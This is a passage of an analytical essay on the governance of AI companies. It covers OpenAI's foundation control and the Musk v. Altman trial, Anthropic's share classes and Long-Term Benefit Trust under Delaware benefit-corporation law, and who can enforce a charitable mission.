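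Some directors also have stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman and D'Angelo both own shares in Cerebras, and the report puts Altman's stakes in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion. Directors with these stakes can gain from OpenAI's spending in a way that no table of OpenAI's shareholders would show, though the stakes don't prove that OpenAI overpaid its suppliers.

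The company must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September, before the first year was over, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. A report would be especially useful for judging how OpenAI distributes its gains, since the agreement has no numerical target the public could use to measure this.

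### The case that the Foundation does too little

On the day of the recapitalization, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the business. Not For Private Gain called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Not For Private Gain's main concern is the divided loyalty of directors who serve on both boards. A director who approves a costly delay to protect the mission must also answer for the lost revenue as a director of the company. It argues that the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the shared directors means nothing if they put the company first. Class N would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights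 for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid, which suggests that protecting the board was at least part of their appeal.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement addresses this with an annual training course on the directors' separate duties. The course can help clear up confusion about those duties, but it does little about a director who understands them and prefers growth.

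OpenAI replies that its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Foundation's formal powers make this a reasonable claim. It appoints every director and can block some major decisions, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of directors and a large enough majority of stockholders can override it. OpenAI also defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and make the mission and commercial success advance together. This is persuasive when the two coincide, but a separate board would have more freedom to choose the mission when they conflict.

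### Ben & Jerry's and the case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that directors like those of OpenAI's nonprofit may go too far and hurt both investors and the mission. They call such directors self-appointed guardians, because the directors choose their own successors and can override investors without answering to anyone who might replace them. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company with a long record of progressive activism.

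When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give nine of the 11 board seats to independent directors who elected their own successors. These directors had authority over the company's social mission, the integrity of its brand and its charitable giving, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board has said that it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

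The arrangement broke down in July 2021. Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors said sales there were inconsistent with the company's values. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical social mission. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever also lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period. It published disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott may explain only part of the fall.

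In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. This made the sales harder to stop than they had been before the independent directors tried to end them. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and in 2025 it moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. That company imposed term limits that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, and former directors are challenging the changes in court.

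Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, yet Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, a senior executive whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded staff, later started competing companies. If the directors acted to make OpenAI safer, they may have made it less safe.

The comparison has limits because two cases can't show how often guardians fail, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to the Ben & Jerry's disputes. Part of the problem at Ben & Jerry's was also that the guardians had too little power. Its directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent, and a later owner could rewrite the bylaws to remove them. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can veto a sale of material assets and any bylaw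 change that specifically weakens Class N. Neither veto would stop OpenAI's researchers from leaving, so the 2023 crisis is the more relevant warning.

Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The current directors know what happened to their predecessors, and holding OpenAI back achieves less when rivals are equally advanced. The Foundation also earns money when the company does well. Fried and Reiter worry more about later decades, when directors nobody can now predict will hold the same powers.

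### Other companies under foundation control

Foundations have controlled some large companies for a long time without such crises. The Hershey Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes in The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and funds medical research and other charitable work. Both companies also have public investors, so a foundation can keep long-term control of a company listed on the stock market.

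Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four purposes depend on the company's profits, so these foundations generally want what other shareholders want. But the OpenAI Foundation may have to reject a profitable product because it could harm humanity, which makes a serious conflict with investors more likely.

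The examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk are no more encouraging for people who hope the Foundation will use its control to spread OpenAI's gains. The charitable money there comes from the foundations' ownership stakes. Their control keeps that income secure, but it doesn't require the companies to charge less or give away other shareholders' profits. If OpenAI's directors come to see the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, the same will largely be true of OpenAI. Investors would then have less to fear from the Foundation, and the public's share of the profits would depend on how much of OpenAI the Foundation still owned.

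## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Unlike OpenAI's business, Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so its founders and investors can keep its profits without breaking charity law. If Anthropic's mission limits who gets the gains, the limit has to come from its legal form as a public benefit corporation or from the trust that elects most of its directors.

### The duty to balance

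Delaware added the public benefit corporation (PBC) to its corporation law in 2013. Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and higher returns for stockholders don't qualify. Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate. Neither section ranks these interests, so a board can decide how much weight to give the public benefit.

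A court would not check the balance closely either. Under section 365, directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few business decisions fail that test. The section also says that directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. A farmer who would benefit greatly from cheaper AI therefore has no claim against the directors, although stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over the balance. Since 2020, owning the company's stock has not by itself given a director a conflict of interest, so directors with many shares can vote for a dividend that pays them too.

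The public benefit corporation (PBC) form mainly gives directors permission to put something ahead of profit. In 1919, Michigan's supreme court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay its stockholders about $19 million, after Henry Ford had stopped special dividends and said he wanted to spread the benefits of his business through lower prices and more jobs. In 2010, a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of the classified-ads site craigslist, reasoning that directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a goal other than its value to stockholders. In practice, an ordinary board can nearly always cut prices or give to charity if it explains that stockholders will benefit in the long run. A PBC's board doesn't need that explanation, and can admit that a decision will cost stockholders money.

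When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it acknowledged that the PBC form makes it lawful for directors to weigh the public's interests, but doesn't give them a reason to or make them accountable to the public. Stockholders still elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock.

### Three uses for $10 billion

A hypothetical PBC has Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It has $10 billion that it doesn't need for its business, and its board is choosing between a dividend, lower prices and a gift to global health.

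| Choice | Who receives the money | Best justification under section 365 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | Stockholders, in proportion to their shares | Stockholders' financial interests | Yes |
| Lower prices | Customers | The interests of people the company affects | Yes |
| Gift to global health | Mostly poor people, few of them customers | A broad reading of "benefit of humanity" | Probably |

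The dividend is easy to defend, even though none of it goes to the public. The directors could reason that the company already serves humanity through its products and safety research, and that investors who never receive anything will stop funding them. Lower prices are about as easy to defend, because customers are among the people the company's conduct affects, and a price cut may also attract new ones.

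The gift has the weakest connection to the statute, although it would probably do the most good. A child with malaria may never have come across the company's AI, and paying for the child's treatment doesn't develop or maintain AI. The directors would have to rely on the last words of the purpose, or argue that advanced AI affects everyone. They could also use the general power of Delaware corporations to make charitable donations, though courts expect these to be reasonable in size. OpenAI Group's board would find the gift easier to justify, because its mission is about who benefits from AGI.

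If $5,000 can save one life, the gift would save two million people. The board could still lawfully choose the dividend. Under Section 365, the directors must consider the people who would benefit from each choice, but they don't have to choose whatever does the most good.

The board could still break the law in how it made the choice. The decision would not be disinterested if the gift went to a charity run by the chair's husband, and it would not be informed if the directors approved it in ten minutes without looking at the accounts. A dividend would be unlawful if the company had neither the surplus nor the recent profits that Delaware requires. A board that resolved never to consider the public benefit would also breach its duty, but it could avoid that breach by discussing the public benefit at each meeting and still pay the dividend.

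Real AI companies are more likely to spend the $10 billion on computing, which the statute also allows. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30. Its commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. For some years, then, gifts and price cuts at Anthropic will mostly compete for money with payments to its suppliers. Directors who prefer to spend on computing can plausibly say that it serves both the stockholders and the mission.

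### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In the stock market filing of October 26, 2026, Anthropic described its capital and governance structure as "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, and only two carry any right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
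| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

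The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, even if the company issues more stock, so the founders decide who fills those three seats. Anthropic states in the filing that holders of Class A stock, the public shares, generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' share of the votes in Anthropic is far larger than their share of its economic value. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. On those figures, the seven founders own roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's economic value. They have pledged to give away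 most of it, but they will keep control after doing so, because it comes from the separate Class F shares.

The founders' control has two limits. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust would still elect a majority of the board, and Class A holders would decide the general vote.

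Anthropic's Class N shares give large investors profits without votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control of the board. Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent after the listing. All seven companies that bought shares in the private sale received Class N. Several also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so they profit both as owners and as suppliers.

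None of the five classes directs profits to the public. The trust's share carries no right to profits, so the trust has nothing to distribute, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns a stake it can sell or draw income from. Some charities own Anthropic stock but do not always control the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of charitable stockholders.

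The nearest thing to a share for the public is a fund the company set up eight days before the filing. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent the company's value rises above a baseline. These are ordinary Class N shares, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could give in different ways, including by paying particular groups of people directly.

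If Anthropic paid a $10 billion dividend after its listing, Amazon would receive about $1.46 billion and Google about $1.34 billion. The fund's 5 percent would entitle it to about $500 million, but that money would stay inside Anthropic until the company gave it away. The nondistribution constraint doesn't apply to the fund, and Anthropic's board ultimately controls it. So the commitment is a real plan, but it gives the public much less legal protection than a separate charity with the same 5 percent would.

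### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the public benefit. They therefore have the same balancing duty as the directors, which includes considering stockholders' financial interests.

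The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose their successors by majority vote. Terms last one year, and the trustees can renew them without limit. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, an organization that compares charities by how much good they do. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. This group is well qualified to judge a plan for sharing gains if it ever receives one.

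Anthropic designed the trust to address externalities rather than to govern how the company distributes its gains. Externalities, the starting point of its 2023 explanation, are the costs and benefits that a business imposes on people who aren't party to its deals. The public has no way to bargain over the risk of a catastrophe as customers and suppliers do over price. The company therefore expected the trust to focus on extreme events and long-range issues rather than day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy". Prices and dividends would normally count as ordinary commercial strategy. But Anthropic included "large-scale economic disruption" among the externalities of AI, so trustees who saw AI impoverishing millions of people would have good grounds to act.

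The trustees would have to act through the directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions. By Anthropic's own narrower account, the trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, and its directors can then vote against them.

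The trust took a long time to get its majority on Anthropic's board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024, and had the right to elect a majority from that November. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors made up most of the board until April 2026, when the trust appointed the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan. This was still within the four years Anthropic had allowed in 2023.

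The trust's majority didn't last long in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that Kreps resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote against the trust during those months. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three of the seven board seats on its own.

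Anthropic has stated a more generous goal outside its legal documents. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company under five headings, one of which is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". The trustees contributed a closing commentary. "Everyone" is stronger than any wording in the company's certificate, and directors who want to share the gains can cite it. But Anthropic wrote the heading and can change it in next year's report, whereas changing the certificate takes a vote.

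### Changing or ending the trust

Stockholders have always had some way to overrule the trust, through provisions Anthropic calls a "failsafe". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

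For months nobody outside knew how large they were. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then obtained the certificate from Delaware in 2024 and published the majorities needed to amend its provisions on the trust. Stockholders could use either of two routes:

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50 percent of the Series A and 75 percent of the other voting preferred |
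| One general vote | 75 percent of all general voting power | 85 percent of all general voting power |

Investors usually buy preferred stock in private funding rounds, and Series A was an early round. The trust's own shares and nonvoting stock did not count under either route. An amendment also needed the votes of at least 75 percent of the directors, or four on a board of five. At least two of the three directors chosen by the trust would therefore have had to agree to weaken the trust. This protected it quite well against a change to the certificate.

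But stockholders might not need to change the certificate. Loops read a later version in October 2026 and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that governs the trustees. AI Lab Watch had suspected the same two years earlier. If so, stockholders could leave the Class T share in place and still change who controls it or what the trustees may do with it.

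According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, Anthropic published the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders with its October filing. The older percentages applied to the private company, before the listing replaced its mix of preferred and common stock with the present classes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Earlier accounts had described the override as a power of investors.

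Suppose Anthropic had kept the rule that 85 percent of general votes could change the trust. The founders now have 50.1 percent of those votes and Class A holders have 49.9 percent, so each side could block the other. To reach 85 percent, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees have taken over much of the role that outside stockholders would play in this example.

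The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Rijo reports they lose if they go to work for a rival. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, staff got their way by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, but they would lose it if they carried out a similar threat.

### Workable or weak?

Jesse Fried and Kobi Reiter, who warn against mission guardians whom nobody can remove, think Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's because of the override, which lets a supermajority of investors end the trust. Fortune (2026) reported their view in June, before the terms of the listing were public. Anthropic's investors could use this power if the trustees pursued the mission in a way that ruined the company, while OpenAI's investors have no such power and may have to rely on a staff revolt. Trustees who know they can be removed also have a reason to persuade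 stockholders before doing anything drastic.

Anthropic explains the override by calling the trust an experiment and writing that it's rare to get something like this right on the first try. Trustees might prove incompetent, or the legal wording might have unintended effects. In a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, John Morley of Yale Law School and the other lawyers who designed the trust add that the override protects stockholders' interests.

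Critics answer that the trust can't restrain stockholders who can dismiss it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post written before the thresholds for changing the trust came out, argues this on the grounds that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and that the trust agreement let the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce it. Because the details were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. When AI Lab Watch later found the thresholds, it considered them slightly reassuring but thought the ones in force until November 2025 were "pretty low".

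Publishing the agreement answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the deeper objection that stockholders can override the trust. That objection is stronger for the division of gains than for safety. Stockholders lose money if the trust's directors delay a dangerous model, but they would also lose money if the model caused a disaster. They have no such reason to welcome giving their profits away. If the company is worth $2 trillion and the board proposes to give 1 percent of all future profits to the public, stockholders lose about $20 billion, which may not be worth a fight with the trust. If the board proposes to give away half, they lose about $1 trillion, and almost any fight is worth it. The override therefore leaves the trust's directors fairly free to share modest amounts but makes it difficult to share very large ones.

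The override matters more because founders and employees own a good deal of Anthropic's stock, so they would be voting partly on their own wealth. The founders' pledges to give money away weaken that motive, since they might be willing to let the company give that money away instead, though they may still prefer to choose the recipients themselves. Employees have made no such collective pledge, and many of them will have most of their savings in the company's shares.

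The listing also weakened the argument that investors need an override before they will trust such a company. Outside investors bought the shares even though their votes generally change nothing. They may have been relying on the founders to protect the share price, or they may have wanted a stake in a fast-growing company. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. But most of those companies had founders who wanted profits, and investors might be less patient with trustees who wanted to give profits away.

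For ordinary governance, Fried and Reiter have the better argument. A trust that could never correct its mistakes would be a poor experiment, and the override has not stopped the trustees from choosing directors. But the critics are right about the hardest case for sharing gains. If AI made Anthropic's owners enormously rich while most people lost their wages, insiders would have the most reason to stop the trustees just when the trustees had the most reason to act. The trust looks even less like a body for distributing wealth than like one for AI safety, and Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about safety, already thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

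### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders tried and failed to win more independence from Google, which bought the London laboratory in 2014. They negotiated for years, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, tying the research more closely to Google's products.

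DeepMind's mission therefore has no legal body to protect it. Alphabet's directors may approve cheap products or large donations, like those of any big company, but no statute requires them to weigh DeepMind's mission against profit, and no outside trustees choose them. Timing also mattered. Anthropic's founders wrote the first version of their trust into the documents for an early funding round, when investors could accept the terms or decline to invest. DeepMind's founders had already sold the company, so they had to ask its owner to give up control.

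Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had a legal duty to the public and dropped it. Musk set up the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By May 9, 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up that status. It made no announcement, and the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. A company's owners can thus drop the duty quietly and without a vote by the public whose interests it protected.

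Anthropic could not do this as easily. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of stockholders before a PBC could become an ordinary corporation, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the certificate demands more. Under that default, the founders' 50.1 percent could decide the stockholders' vote. But the board has to propose the change first, and the trust elects four of its seven members. As long as the trust fills its seats and keeps its powers, it can protect the duty to balance, but that duty doesn't require Anthropic to share its profits with anyone else.

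## Who can enforce the mission

Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to "the public beneficiaries" of the charity. If the mission is to benefit all of humanity, those beneficiaries are everyone alive, and almost none of them could sue the directors. So Premise 4, that someone can and will enforce the promise, depends on a few officials, insiders and investors.

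### Why the public can't sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In an American federal court, plaintiffs normally have to show a concrete injury of their own that the court can put right. A customer whom OpenAI overcharged could show that, but a farmer in Malawi who might have been richer if OpenAI had shared its profits could not, because billions of people have the same complaint and nobody knows what the farmer's share would have been.

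Charity law has an older version of this rule. Latsonas explains that a charity's donors and intended beneficiaries generally can't sue to make it spend money as they expected. Under English common law, the Crown protected the public's interest in charities, and in the United States that job passed to the state attorneys general. The rule helps keep charities from spending their funds on defending conflicting lawsuits. If anyone could sue OpenAI's charity, for example, one plaintiff might demand cheaper AI and another might demand grants for malaria treatment.

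Courts sometimes make an exception and let members of a small, identifiable group of beneficiaries sue. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the highest court of the District of Columbia let elderly widows sue over a charity's plan to close the home it ran for women like them. Humanity is far from being such a group, so a mission to benefit everyone can have fewer enforcers than a mission to serve a few dozen people.

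People without standing can still put arguments to a judge. Twelve former OpenAI employees did so in April 2025 by filing a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. But people who file such a brief can't ask for a remedy of their own or appeal the ruling.

### What an attorney general can do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have standing to sue by statute. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* notes that the judge in Musk's case stressed this repeatedly in a March 2025 ruling. Dorff, a law professor, told Lovely that the statutory right is ordinary, but that it is unusual that an attorney general might act on it.

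An attorney general can accuse a charity's directors of neglecting their duties or diverting its assets, and can ask a court to block a transaction, order the return of assets or remove directors. Removal is a real possibility. When Musk's lawyers asked for Altman's removal from the nonprofit's board, they cited two earlier cases, both brought by California's attorney general. California law also lets the attorney general authorize a private person or group to sue over a charity's assets. A coalition like EyesOnOpenAI could ask for that permission, but the attorney general can refuse.

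The October 2025 agreement adds a contract to these general powers. Either side can take a dispute about it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so California could sue over a broken term without first proving a wider breach of charity law. The agreement doesn't specify a penalty, and the court would probably order OpenAI to comply. Ending the agreement requires the written consent of both parties, so a future OpenAI board couldn't end it alone, though a future attorney general could agree to drop it.

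The agreement also entitles the attorney general to information. Senior managers of the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before a change in the company's stated mission or a move of either headquarters out of California, as it must before a change of control or a cut in Class N's rights. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the notice at the Foundation's expense.

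However, the right to notice does not let an attorney general veto a decision. An attorney general who objected would have about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to change its plans or persuade a judge to stop it. The list also omits the decisions that most directly divide the gains. The clause does not require notice when OpenAI Group pays a dividend or issues non-voting stock, or when the Foundation sells its own ordinary shares.

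The agreement's terms apply only to its two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. If OpenAI failed to publish its required annual report on the mission, a member of the public could complain to the attorney general but couldn't sue under the agreement. OpenAI Group is not a party, so California would have to enforce the company's promises mainly through the nonprofit Foundation that controls it. The attorney general reserved all other rights and could still bring an ordinary charity case over conduct the agreement doesn't mention.

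### Are two attorneys general enough?

The best argument for relying on the attorneys general is that no private plaintiff has won anything comparable to what they obtained in 2025. Over about a year of review, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit's stake grew as a percentage of the company. The California agreement lists 21 numbered terms before the attorney general's promise not to object.

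They also acted before the deal closed, when changing it was still fairly easy. Once people have bought shares or taken jobs because of a new structure, undoing it may hurt people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's lawyers made this objection when Musk asked a court to reverse the recapitalization less than six months after it took effect.

The agreement is less demanding than its number of terms suggests. One term requires OpenAI to publish a Charter that was already on its website, and under another, it will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers. None sets a price or a share of profits. California's office is responsible for every charity that holds assets in the state, and the Foundation pays for outside experts only to review the few transactions that require notice.

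The attorneys general may also lack the will to act. The California agreement opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs, its tax payments and the more than $1 billion a year it contributes to the state's economy, and the first numbered term concerns keeping its headquarters in California. An attorney general whose voters gain from OpenAI's growth has a reason to avoid a fight that could slow it. California and Delaware together have about half a percent of the world's population, so nearly all the people OpenAI promised to benefit cannot vote for either official. A settlement could be excellent for Californians and still do very little for the farmer in Malawi.

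California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. This is weak evidence that he is reluctant to enforce the mission, because he was reviewing OpenAI's plans himself and got concessions six months later. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

California's legislature could have made the rules stricter. In early 2025, Assemblymember Diane Papan proposed a bill, AB 501, that would have blocked the kind of restructuring OpenAI was then planning. That April she replaced its text with provisions about liens on aircraft, so the decision stayed with Bonta.

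Attorneys general are therefore fairly good at policing a single large transaction that a charity must report to them, but much less suited to supervising the prices, pay and dividends through which a company divides most of its gains year after year.

### Directors and donors

A charity's directors can sometimes sue fellow directors. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's supreme court let a minority of a medical college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy, the branch of medicine the college existed to teach. A director may also ask a California court to remove another director, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a filing in the Musk case.

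Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so if they sued, they would be challenging decisions they had helped to make. The most likely plaintiffs are therefore the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Either would need evidence strong enough to persuade a judge to overrule a large majority of the board, and could lose his seat at the next election because the directors choose their own successors.

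Donors usually give up control of the money they donate. Someone who donates to a university can't later sue because it spent the money on a stadium. But if the donor gave the money for cancer research and the university accepted it on those terms, the gift may have created a charitable trust, which legally requires the university to use the money only for that purpose. Musk's case against OpenAI depended on whether he had attached such terms to his gifts.

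### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI's charity $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. Of the 26 claims he originally made in the federal case, only two against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman reached the jury. He accused them of breach of charitable trust for using his gifts for something other than their charitable purpose, and of unjust enrichment for keeping gains from those gifts that in fairness they should give back. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

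Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers removed several of the other claims before trial. Three were derivative, meaning Musk brought them on behalf of the nonprofit rather than himself, and she ruled that he had no standing to do so. In March 2025 she also refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. If there was a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune explained at the time that without a trust Musk would have no standing to challenge the plan.

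OpenAI tried to end the case in January 2026 and failed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. She also ruled that he could sue even though he had given the money through an intermediary. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that the judge later let Musk drop his fraud claims, on the Friday before the trial began.

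### Who would have received the money

The remedy Musk asked for changed three weeks before the trial. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's filing, his only stated remedy was that the OpenAI nonprofit should pay him more than $100 billion. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, used a formula with three factors:

Musk's award = value of the company × nonprofit's share of it × part of that share due to Musk's contributions.

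If the company was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's share was 26 percent and Musk's contributions accounted for half of that share, the award would be $65 billion. The one-half is invented for illustration. The claim was strange because Musk accused others of looting a charity, yet his remedy would have taken tens of billions of dollars from that charity and given them to its richest donor.

On April 7, Musk asked instead for all "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, to go to the charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, reverse the October 2025 recapitalization, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI's lawyers called this an ambush. They argued that recovering money for the nonprofit was the kind of derivative claim the judge had already said Musk couldn't bring.

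If OpenAI's lawyers were right, a donor may have standing to seek money personally, but needs the attorney general to sue if the money is to go to the charity. The public would want the charity to get the money, and a donor who wins it personally makes the charity poorer.

Musk's request to reverse the recapitalization was also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified before trial that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 recapitalization. One of Musk's lawyers had told the judge that the review by the attorneys general had nothing to do with the issues in the case.

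### A verdict on timing

The trial began on April 27, and the jury heard three weeks of evidence. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, had wanted control of the company himself, and had sued only after starting a competitor.

On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they didn't get past the first question on the verdict form.

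Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to have arisen on or after August 5, 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he claimed had removed the profit caps. But according to the breakdown in the Ithildin digest, Microsoft's return on that investment was still capped at six times what it invested. OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit business openly in 2019. The jury accepted OpenAI's version of the dates.

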